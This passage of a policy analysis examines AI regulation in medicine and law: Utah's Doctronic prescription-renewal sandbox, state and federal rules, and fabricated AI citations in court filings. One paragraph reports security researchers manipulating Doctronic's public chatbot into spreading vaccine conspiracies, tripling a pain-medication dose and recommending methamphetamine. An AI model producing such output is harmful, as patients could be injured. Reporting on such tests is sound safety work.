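Boards have begun to use AI in their own work too. Humayun Chaudhry, the Federation's chief executive, writes in *Advancing Medical Regulation* (2026) that the Federation launched an Office of AI Innovation in 2025 to build tools for research, complaint triage and office efficiency. Sherman's slides, *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), which give personal views and not the Federation's, describe a tool that summarises complaints and flags the urgent ones. Another tool, which several state boards are testing, helps draft board orders for the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of actions against clinicians. North Dakota's board has bought an AI tool for its investigations.

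Sherman maintains that none of these uses affects a licensing decision. That is true of meeting minutes but doubtful for triage. If the software gives a serious complaint a low priority, the doctor may keep practising for months before anyone investigates, and the patient who complained has no way of knowing why.

Few AI-specific rules seem to cover this work. Sherman advises boards to remove names before using an outside tool, to have a person check every fact and citation, and to assume that the public may one day read AI drafts. The Federation can't impose a staff rule on its members, and its 2024 policy encourages boards to use AI but says little else about that use. General state laws on confidentiality and public records still apply, as does any policy that the board or its state has adopted. Sherman also asks boards whether they have a written policy on staff use.

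### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah offers the best test of what happens when a state lets AI take over part of a doctor's job. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce. The office can set aside state rules for a limited time, with the consent of the agency that normally enforces them, so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. This arrangement is often called a regulatory sandbox.

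In October 2025, Utah's AI office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service started in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026 as the first of its kind in the country.

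Under the agreement, Doctronic's system may authorise renewals of existing prescriptions. The licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice over these renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. Federal law, privacy law and a patient's right to sue stay in force. The agreement is in effect a tool rule for a single company.

#### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

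Suppose a man in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. He opens an account with Doctronic, which must tell him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. An outside service verifies his identity. He then photographs his pill bottle, and the system checks that the name on it matches his and reads the drug and dose. It also checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a Utah-licensed provider.

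Next the system asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, allergies or new illnesses. It checks his other medicines for dangerous combinations and asks whether he has had the right lab tests. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must refer him to a doctor, and he can ask for one at any point.

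The system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It could still renew more than 170 drugs on the original list, from vitamin supplements to antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI office has since removed two, a headache drug that contains butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

Pharmacists provide one remaining check by a licensed person. Doctronic must mark each renewal as AI-generated, and a pharmacist who has doubts can send the renewal to one of the company's doctors. But a pharmacist may not know that the man skipped his last blood test.

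The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered in the original agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the system has sent it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases referred to doctors |

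Reviewing 250 cases can reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the usual 95% confidence limit (roughly three divided by the number of cases). If they still found none after all 1,250 patients, the limit would be 0.24%, or about one renewal in 400. In phase three, a doctor would review at most one renewal in ten, so no doctor would see most individual mistakes.

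The published agreement also lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened one condition. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase two, and the office must still approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 cholesterol renewals would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles blood thinners.

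#### The doctor named on the prescription

The FAQ repeatedly tells patients that a doctor remains responsible. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office says the licensing standards for that doctor are "untouched".

The signed agreement is hard to reconcile with this. In it, the division also promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who personally reviews a renewal in phase one does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the division could probably still discipline that doctor. In phase three, the system would send out most renewals without individual review. If one of them harmed a patient, the division would have agreed not to take its usual action against the company or the doctor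 named on the label, unless Doctronic had broken the agreement.

The patient could still sue. According to the FAQ, companies must self-insure or carry malpractice cover that includes AI, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. These protections matter, but they compensate patients after an injury, whereas licensing is supposed to keep unsafe practitioners away from them.

#### The board's letter and the state's answer

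On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office, strongly recommending that it suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

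The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that the pilot was still in phase one, so a doctor approved every renewal. Several medical professionals had also reviewed the plan before the launch, and it included many of their suggestions. The state reminded the board that its role was advisory and said that 11 of the 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law. It invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

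The state had a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a doctor was checking every renewal. Its answer to the board's deeper objection, about renewals that no doctor assesses, was weaker. Phase-one review would need good enough results and a large enough sample to show that doctors can safely stop checking renewals.

The board also compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill, whereas Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both happen, so a fair test would compare the AI with the care patients actually receive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, took this approach when it considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. It assessed the benefits of access against the information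 clinicians routinely have when they renew a drug.

On 21 May the board unanimously ratified its letter in a public meeting. Two public members who hadn't signed the letter were present. This largely resolved the procedural complaint. At the June meeting James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, objected that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals, but it still has no veto.

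#### Results so far

The evidence is limited but mostly reassuring. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Where doctors and the system had disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

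The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the board, also reports that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious. Agreement between doctors is a sensible benchmark, since doctors often disagree. But the slides give no figures. If reviewers saw the system's recommendation before forming their own view, some of the agreement could be due to reviewers deferring to the AI. The office has started an independent evaluation, which should carry more weight than the company's reports.

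Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, triple a patient's dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Utah's renewal service has separate safeguards, and an ordinary patient has little reason to trick it. But the agreement covers only renewals, so its restrictions don't apply to the chatbot, which anyone can use without a doctor.

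#### The pilots after October 2026

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic and an earlier participant, Legion Health, already do. Nolla Health's system will diagnose and treat mild acne, and Expect Fitness will offer physical therapy, including for women who have recently given birth. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of Utah's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

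Nolla's conditions are much stricter than Doctronic's original ones. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the doctors and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI has stopped every time the rules required it to. A severe injury or critical system failure brings back full human review. The conditions are stricter partly because starting a drug is riskier than renewing one, but the medical board's criticism probably contributed too.

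Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Any extension required a fresh decision by the AI office, which its FAQ does not record.

### Four ways to regulate the system itself

#### A licence for software

One long-term model that the Utah office put to the board would treat an AI system like a new doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate its training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then discipline it. A suspension would be powerful because it would stop the system for every patient at once. But medical licensing relies on the holder staying much the same from week to week, whereas a provider can replace an AI system's underlying model overnight. A workable licence would have to cover a particular version and require new tests after significant changes. Other states may reject the idea outright. Sherman reports that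 Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold a licence.

#### Federal device law

The FDA already regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly or acts alone.

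The agency has some experience with autonomous products. It authorised its first autonomous AI system, IDx-DR, in 2018. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests within limits set by a clinician. A maker has to show evidence for a defined use before selling such a product, so device law can prevent harm as well as punish it.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. Utah can't waive federal law, so Doctronic relies on the FDA's continued restraint. Whether device law applies also depends on what a product is for, which makes it awkward to apply to a general chatbot whose provider disclaims any medical purpose.

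#### Bans on posing as a clinician

California's Assembly Bill 489, signed in October 2025, makes companies that develop or deploy AI subject to the state's bans on falsely implying that one holds a health-care licence. It also gives the relevant licensing board jurisdiction over violations. A legislature can therefore give boards some power over software companies, which boards usually lack.

Bans on chatbots claiming medical credentials are easy to follow and hard to object to, since no honest provider needs its chatbot to make such claims. But they leave most of the danger in place, because a chatbot that truthfully describes itself as software can still recommend the wrong dose.

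Illinois went further for mental health. A law signed there in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

#### Suits for unlicensed practice

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, to stop its bots from posing as licensed clinicians. Sherman notes that test bots had produced fake Pennsylvania licence numbers on request. The suit targets the company directly and needs no new AI statute. The case is comparatively easy because giving a fake licence number resembles ordinary impersonation. It would be much harder to decide when a chatbot's frank answer about a rash becomes the practice of medicine, because people have been getting similar information from books and websites for years.

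### Calls to bring the doctor back

Many critics of Utah's pilot would prefer to restore the gatekeeper. On 30 July 2026 eleven organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and the National Association of Social Workers, asked the Federation to press its member boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators have reviewed their legality and safety. They proposed that boards

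- hold a licensed clinician accountable for every prescription, diagnosis and treatment recommendation, after a meaningful review of the patient's circumstances
- require records of when doctors override or reject the AI
- require clear disclosure to patients
- make sure that investigators can later see what the AI relied on and recommended
- coordinate with federal regulators where a system may be a medical device.

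Requiring a doctor to review every prescription would end autonomous prescribing. The demand for records is more useful for rules on the tool, because records would help any regulator find out what had gone wrong.

The organisations were also right that the early evidence was weak. Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study provides little evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on the same heart drug for another year.

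The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, and the American College of Physicians have both warned against AI prescriptions, according to Axios. Their members are not hostile to AI in general. An AMA survey published in June 2026, which Sherman cites, found that 81% of doctors used it, more than twice the share in 2023.

The Federation has not yet taken a position on autonomous systems. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), released on 19 May, describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, particularly on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. The group will cover services sold directly to patients, state sandboxes and the standard of care for AI tools, and its report is due in April 2027. Any guidelines will not bind anyone until a state adopts them, and boards will still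 need new statutes to gain power over companies.

### What strict tool rules could cost patients

One argument against strict rules is that they could harm people who can't easily see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least part of the county, and some have no provider at all. A patient there who can't renew a prescription through AI may go several weeks without blood-pressure tablets. A regulator that counts only the harm AI causes will miss the harm to patients who go without treatment.

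Supporters of the pilot sometimes overstate how much faster renewals would help. The proposal puts the direct health-care cost of Americans not taking their medicines as prescribed at $100 billion to $300 billion a year. But people also stop because a drug is expensive or makes them feel ill, and faster renewals wouldn't fix that. Doctronic also already sells video visits for $39 with more than 100 doctors in Utah, so many patients have another option. The pilot should eventually show whether AI reduces missed doses, if the state measures them.

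Speed is a second concern. The Federation itself warned in 2024 that rules for specific medical uses of AI would "prove ineffective" because regulators can't keep pace with the technology. Full device review for every new version could also favour large companies that can afford it. Utah's approach has an advantage because the office can change a contract within weeks, as it did with Doctronic's drug list, and can cancel it at any time for any reason.

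Regulating the tool also divides authority among more bodies. In Utah, the AI office, the licensing division, the medical board and the FDA all have some claim to supervise the same renewal, but the company needed only two of them to sign. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar tension in Arizona, Delaware and Texas. According to Sherman, four states had enacted sandboxes for health-care AI by June 2026, and seven more had bills pending. Federal proposals, meanwhile, would restrict states' power to regulate AI.

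Public Citizen and its allies want technology offices to defer to medical boards on clinical questions. The boards' expertise is a good reason to consult them before a launch, which Utah failed to do. Giving them a veto is harder to justify, because practising doctors dominate most boards and have a financial interest in reserving work for doctors. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board that ordered an AI company out of the market on its own authority could face the same challenge.

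Strict rules could also push patients towards tools with fewer safeguards. Utah's renewal service must verify the patient's identity, check for a newer prescription and refer difficult cases to a doctor. If the state closed it, a patient who couldn't get an appointment could still ask a general chatbot how to stretch their last ten tablets over a month.

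## Whether rules on outsiders change what they do

People who would bind an institution's staff first tend to doubt that the institution can influence people it doesn't employ. Those who would bind everyone who files papers think a signature and the threat of a sanction are enough. Fabricated citations are the best available test of this disagreement, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists.

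### What the counts show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the database behind most of the published numbers. He adds a decision when a court or tribunal discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that someone relied on material an AI model made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he includes some decisions that leave the AI use unconfirmed. Most entries involve invented cases, and others involve false quotations or real cases that don't support the point they're cited for. The database leaves out fabrications that nobody notices and those that a judge notices but doesn't mention.

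According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. By 23 November 2026 he had 2,334 cases from dozens of countries. The quarterly count had fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". He also doubts that they were ever a major problem for the courts.

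By contrast, other counts suggest a rapid increase. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, which counts only US federal cases, found 367 in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, well over twice the 2025 quarterly average. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had logged 76 suspected and confirmed cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

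These figures are mostly consistent. Cases rose steeply through 2025 and seem to have peaked around the first quarter of 2026, when the UIC count ends and the decline in Charlotin's figures begins. Running totals obscure a decline because they can level off but never fall. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe steady growth among both lawyers and self-represented litigants in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, but their graph plots cumulative cases. Lee's figures are also running totals, though 24 additions in eight weeks do not suggest a decline in Britain.

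Delays in finding cases could also exaggerate the fall. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models respond when legal authority is missing, cites an autumn count of 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added about 227 older decisions after the end of 2025, an increase of 32%. The third quarter of 2026 probably won't grow by as much, which would take it to nearly 500, above the first quarter's present total. By late November the first three quarters came to 1,273, barely more than the earlier count for the whole year to date, which suggests that he was by then adding few older cases. The decline is probably real, but the fourth-quarter figure is too recent to rely on.

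### Who files them, and what courts do about it

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Pfefferkorn at Stanford, uses the database to find out which lawyers get caught. It covers 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025, in which AI had caused or probably caused errors in a lawyer's filing. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 39.5% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

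Pfefferkorn doesn't compare these figures with the share of all court papers that small firms file, so they don't prove that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to cite an invented case. But that wouldn't be surprising, because a lawyer practising alone often has a heavy caseload, nobody to check a draft, and no compliance department to pass on the latest standing order.

The same download contained 160 cases from self-represented litigants, 58% of the two groups combined. A year later the number of US cases had grown more than fivefold, but the split had hardly changed. Vaquill, a legal-data company, analysed the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 885 cases from self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers, or about 60% and 40%. Over that year, lawyers had ethics opinions, training courses and the possible loss of a licence to make them careful, while self-represented litigants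 had almost none of this. Cases in the two groups still grew at nearly the same pace, which is a reason to doubt that professional discipline does much to prevent them. However, lawyers may have taken up AI faster, which would hide some of the effect of discipline.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers often lack access to commercial legal databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. A court rule can warn them about invented cases but can't give them access to a database.

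Courts also treat lawyers and self-represented litigants differently. In one run of entries in Charlotin's database, from late April and early May 2026, nine of the 18 lawyers have a monetary penalty recorded, but none of the 28 self-represented litigants do. Most of the self-represented litigants received a warning.

Even for lawyers, large penalties are the exception. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a dollar amount in 158, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal fees. The largest, about $110,000, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon, where the court also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. According to UIC Law Library, one federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising before it for three months, and another recommended that the state bar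 find a lawyer incompetent to practise. In December 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals sought to make penalties more predictable by setting a fee schedule that charges lawyers for each violation, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Some lawyers are caught more than once, but this is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. Five of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and judges called out one of them in four cases within 30 days. That lawyer may have filed all the papers before the first judge objected. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. But a lawyer who read about *Couvrette* and started checking every citation would not appear in a database of failures.

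### Rules, sanctions, publicity or better models

The number of cases in a given period depends on five things multiplied together: how many papers people file, what share of them AI helps to write, how often the AI makes something up, how often the filer misses it, and how often a court notices and writes about it.

Rules, sanctions and publicity mainly affect how often filers miss a fabrication, though publicity may also put some people off AI altogether. Better models fabricate less often. If AI use doubles while models invent citations a third as often, the number of cases falls by a third, even if nobody checks more carefully.

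Courts' habits also matter, since a judge who wrote three pages about an invented case in 2025 may now just ignore the citation. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Evidence on whether the models improved is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so this result doesn't rule out that people were using better models when the fall began in 2026.

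The timing gives little reason to credit the newest rules with the fall in cases. The count began to fall in the second quarter of 2026, but New York's Part 161 took effect only that June, and the Tenth Circuit's rule is not yet in force. The gap is longer than these dates suggest, because a court may not rule on a paper until months after it is filed, so some of the spring's decisions were about papers from 2025. Some courts have required disclosure since 2023, and cases multiplied anyway. Better models, or the publicity and heavier sanctions of 2025, fit the timing more easily. Charlotin's explanation may well be right, but it is an informed judgement that he hasn't tested against the others.

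### How to find out whether rules work

A proper test would compare courts with and without AI-specific rules, before and after the rules began. A researcher would have to take a random sample of filings from each court, check every citation, and record the date of each filing and whether a lawyer wrote it. Counting entries in a database wouldn't be enough, because a judge who has adopted an AI rule may look harder for violations and write about them more often. Even a rule that worked could then seem to increase the number of cases.

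Courts also tend to adopt rules because they have had trouble, so it is unfair to compare them with courts that have no rules. Comparing judges within the same US federal trial court would avoid this problem, because many of these courts assign new cases at random, and in some only certain judges have an AI order. For example, a study could compare papers filed before Judge Wang in Colorado with papers filed before colleagues who have no AI order. The lawyers, the AI tools they use and the news they read about sanctions would be largely the same.

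The sample would need to be large. If 1% of briefs contained a fabricated citation without a rule and 0.5% did with one, a researcher would need roughly 4,700 briefs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Automatic citation checkers of the kind Liu and colleagues consider could make it feasible to check that many. The result would still understate the effect of a rule if one judge's requirement led lawyers to check all their briefs, including those filed with judges in the district who had no rule.

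Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often fabricated citations occur in courts that require disclosure of AI use and courts that don't. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) contrasts the federal courts in Nebraska and Hawaii, which require disclosure and certification district-wide, with the Illinois Supreme Court, which advises judges against requiring disclosure. But it relies on the rising national total to argue that disclosure has failed, and doesn't compare the number of fabrications in each place.

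Court rules on AI vary within Canada, and researchers could study the differences. Ontario requires a certificate of authenticity in every factum (a written legal argument), whether or not AI was involved, according to Law360 Canada. The Supreme Court of Yukon has required disclosure since 2023 and added a certification duty in 2026, so comparing filings from before and after the change would show what certification adds. Yukon is small, though, and may have too few filings for a clear answer.

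Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central administrative office. This would produce a more complete count of sanctions than one researcher can assemble, but it would still miss any fabrication that nobody caught.

### Why disclosure rules may fail

Before 2024, Canada's Federal Court issued a notice requiring parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings. The court received almost 28,000 filings in 2024. Only "three or four" contained a declaration, Paul Crampton, its chief justice at the time, said in CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, about 280 would have needed a declaration, and little more than 1% of those would have had one.

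Crampton offered three possible explanations: people weren't using AI, didn't know about the notice or were ignoring it. The first became harder to believe when he later said that at conferences, more than half the room would raise their hands when asked who was using AI (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). Lawyers at a conference aren't typical, and many uses of AI need no declaration, but neither point comes close to explaining why there were only four declarations.

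Compliance remained almost non-existent despite the court's promise not to hold a declaration against anyone, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. One reason may be that the promise binds only the court. Crampton wanted declarations partly so that the other side would examine the citations more closely. A lawyer who has carefully checked an AI-assisted brief and declares the AI use therefore invites the opponent to check it again, and may have to answer the client's questions too. A lawyer who has checked nothing has good reason to keep quiet, if they know about the rule at all. As a result, declarations can appear on the more reliable AI-assisted briefs and be missing from the worst ones.

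The risk in not disclosing AI use is also small. The court's first costs order against a lawyer for failing to disclose it, in June 2025, was for $100. The court discovered the AI use only because two of the cases he cited were fake. If he had checked his citations and removed the fake ones, he could have ignored the notice safely.

National Law Review argues that a lawyer reckless enough to break Rule 11 won't be deterred by a second certificate. That is probably true of lawyers, but the certificate also has value as notice to self-represented litigants, which the article leaves out. The design of the form matters too, because when every filer must make a statement, as under Wang's order, anyone who wants to conceal AI use has to lie.

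An article in National Law Review proposes instead that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, and that the court's filing system reject any paper with a case missing. The great advantage of this rule is that it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about AI. But filers can produce copies of invented cases, which the article assumes is impossible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the cases they had cited, and they filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. To catch such fakes, the filing system would need to check each citation against an independent database, and the filer's copies would then add little.

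#### What a detector would tell the court

A court might instead try to enforce disclosure with software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Suppose the software flags 90% of AI-drafted briefs and wrongly flags 5% of the briefs that people wrote themselves. The court runs it on 1,000 briefs that disclose no AI use.

| | If AI drafted 10% of the briefs | If AI drafted 60% of the briefs |
|---|---|---|
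| AI-drafted briefs flagged | 90 of 100 | 540 of 600 |
| Human-written briefs flagged | 45 of 900 | 20 of 400 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 4% |
| AI-drafted briefs missed | 10 | 60 |

At the lower rate of use, a third of the people the court accuses have done nothing wrong and would struggle to prove it. At the higher rate, nearly all the accusations are correct, but the court has to deal with 560 of them, more than half the number of briefs it received.

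Most of those 560 briefs would also be harmless. If 2% of AI-drafted briefs cite an invented case, the 1,000 include 12 such briefs, and the detector would flag about 11 of them and about 549 others. A program that looked up the citations could find all 12 without accusing anyone of using AI.

### Whether staff rules work any better

An institution has far more control over its staff than over outsiders, but outsiders are less able to see whether that control works. About 20 of the US entries that Vaquill counted involve neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those include experts and prosecutors as well as judges. Judges account for so few entries partly because they write far fewer documents than the parties do. But the count may also miss cases in which judges relied on fabricated material, because a litigant who suspects a judge's citation can't demand the kind of explanation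 of its source that the Tenth Circuit ordered from Moore.

The known examples came to light because the mistakes were in documents the parties could read. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge in that case as having relied on AI. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that didn't exist. A month earlier, the newspaper La Presse had reported apparently fictitious citations in a decision of the Quebec Superior Court itself. According to CBA National, nobody has established whether AI produced them.

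Other breaches leave nothing for the parties to find. A clerk might paste a sealed document into a public chatbot, or a judge might let a model choose between two arguments and then write up the result. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canada's Federal Court renewed its promise to consult the public before using AI to decide cases, but litigants mostly have to trust the court to keep it. Schmitz reports that when the court tested AI-written memos alongside ones by its law clerks, judges thought the AI memo was better in almost a quarter of cases. If a clerk secretly used AI for such a memo, a party reading the final decision would be unlikely to notice.

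A court can at least check whether its own staff follow its rules. New York, for example, could sample its Copilot Chat logs. But many of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey would first need to adopt a policy.

A researcher could test some effects of California courts' AI rules without the courts' cooperation, by checking the citations in a sample of orders from superior courts that allow generative AI and from those that prohibit it, before and after the December 2025 deadline for written policies. To study leaks of confidential material or judges who delegate decisions, the researcher would need internal records that the courts would have to agree to share.

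## What outsiders' AI use costs courts and what limiting it would cost litigants

AI makes lawsuits easy to write, but judges still have to read them and defendants still have to answer them, even if every citation is real. People who disagree about whom AI rules should bind therefore also disagree about whether this burden should fall on courts and defendants or on plaintiffs, some of whom couldn't sue without AI.

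### The rise in federal cases without lawyers

Most of the evidence on volume comes from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. It matched them to 46 million docket entries, which record events in a case such as motions, responses and orders.

For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases involved a self-represented party. The share was 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The share is higher in a second federal database, at about 14% in 2022 and 20% in 2025, but the increase is similar.

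Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became slightly less common. The growth was concentrated in the kinds of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights claims, with little in patent and insurance disputes. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022, which makes a purely local explanation unlikely.

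Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The sample had 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026.

The 18% figure covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs. The sample probably includes too few complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, because the public archive depends on uploads by users of a browser extension, many of them lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share among all federal complaints is higher than 18%. The figure is based on 36 of 200 complaints, so its 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 24%.

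### Where the extra docket entries come from

The paper reports that total docket entries from self-represented cases rose 158% per court. This figure compares entries in the first 180 days of cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 with the average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose less, from 16.9 to 23.3, or 38%.

Most of the rest comes from the larger number of cases, which rose 79%, from 23,210 to 41,490. With 1.79 times as many cases and 1.38 times as many entries per case, total entries would be about 2.47 times as high, a rise of 147%, which is close to the reported 158%. Measured proportionally, the number of cases accounts for a little under two-thirds of the rise, and more entries per case account for the remainder.

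The sum is approximate because the case counts are annual and cover all 94 federal districts, while the docket figures cover a single quarter in 54 districts. The two pre-ChatGPT averages also cover different years. Docket entries are a crude measure of work, since a one-line scheduling order and a 40-page motion count equally.

There was also more activity in cases with lawyers on both sides. Shah and Levy put the rise in all civil cases at 31,170 a year, or 14.4%, which implies an earlier total of about 216,500 a year. Subtracting the self-represented cases from these totals gives a rough comparison.

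| | Self-represented cases | Represented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year, before | 23,210 | about 193,200 |
| Cases in fiscal 2025 | 41,490 | about 206,100 |
| Entries per case in the first 180 days, before | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| Entries per case in the first 180 days, mid-2025 | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Implied extra entries a year | about 570,000 | about 1.1 million |

By this estimate, represented cases produced about two-thirds of the extra entries, because they far outnumber self-represented ones. The estimate has the same weaknesses as the previous one, and it probably understates the work that self-represented cases cause, because judges must read those litigants' papers generously and often have to explain procedures that a lawyer would know. Even so, people without lawyers do not seem to be the main cause of the growth in federal courts' paperwork.

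### Whether the courts are struggling

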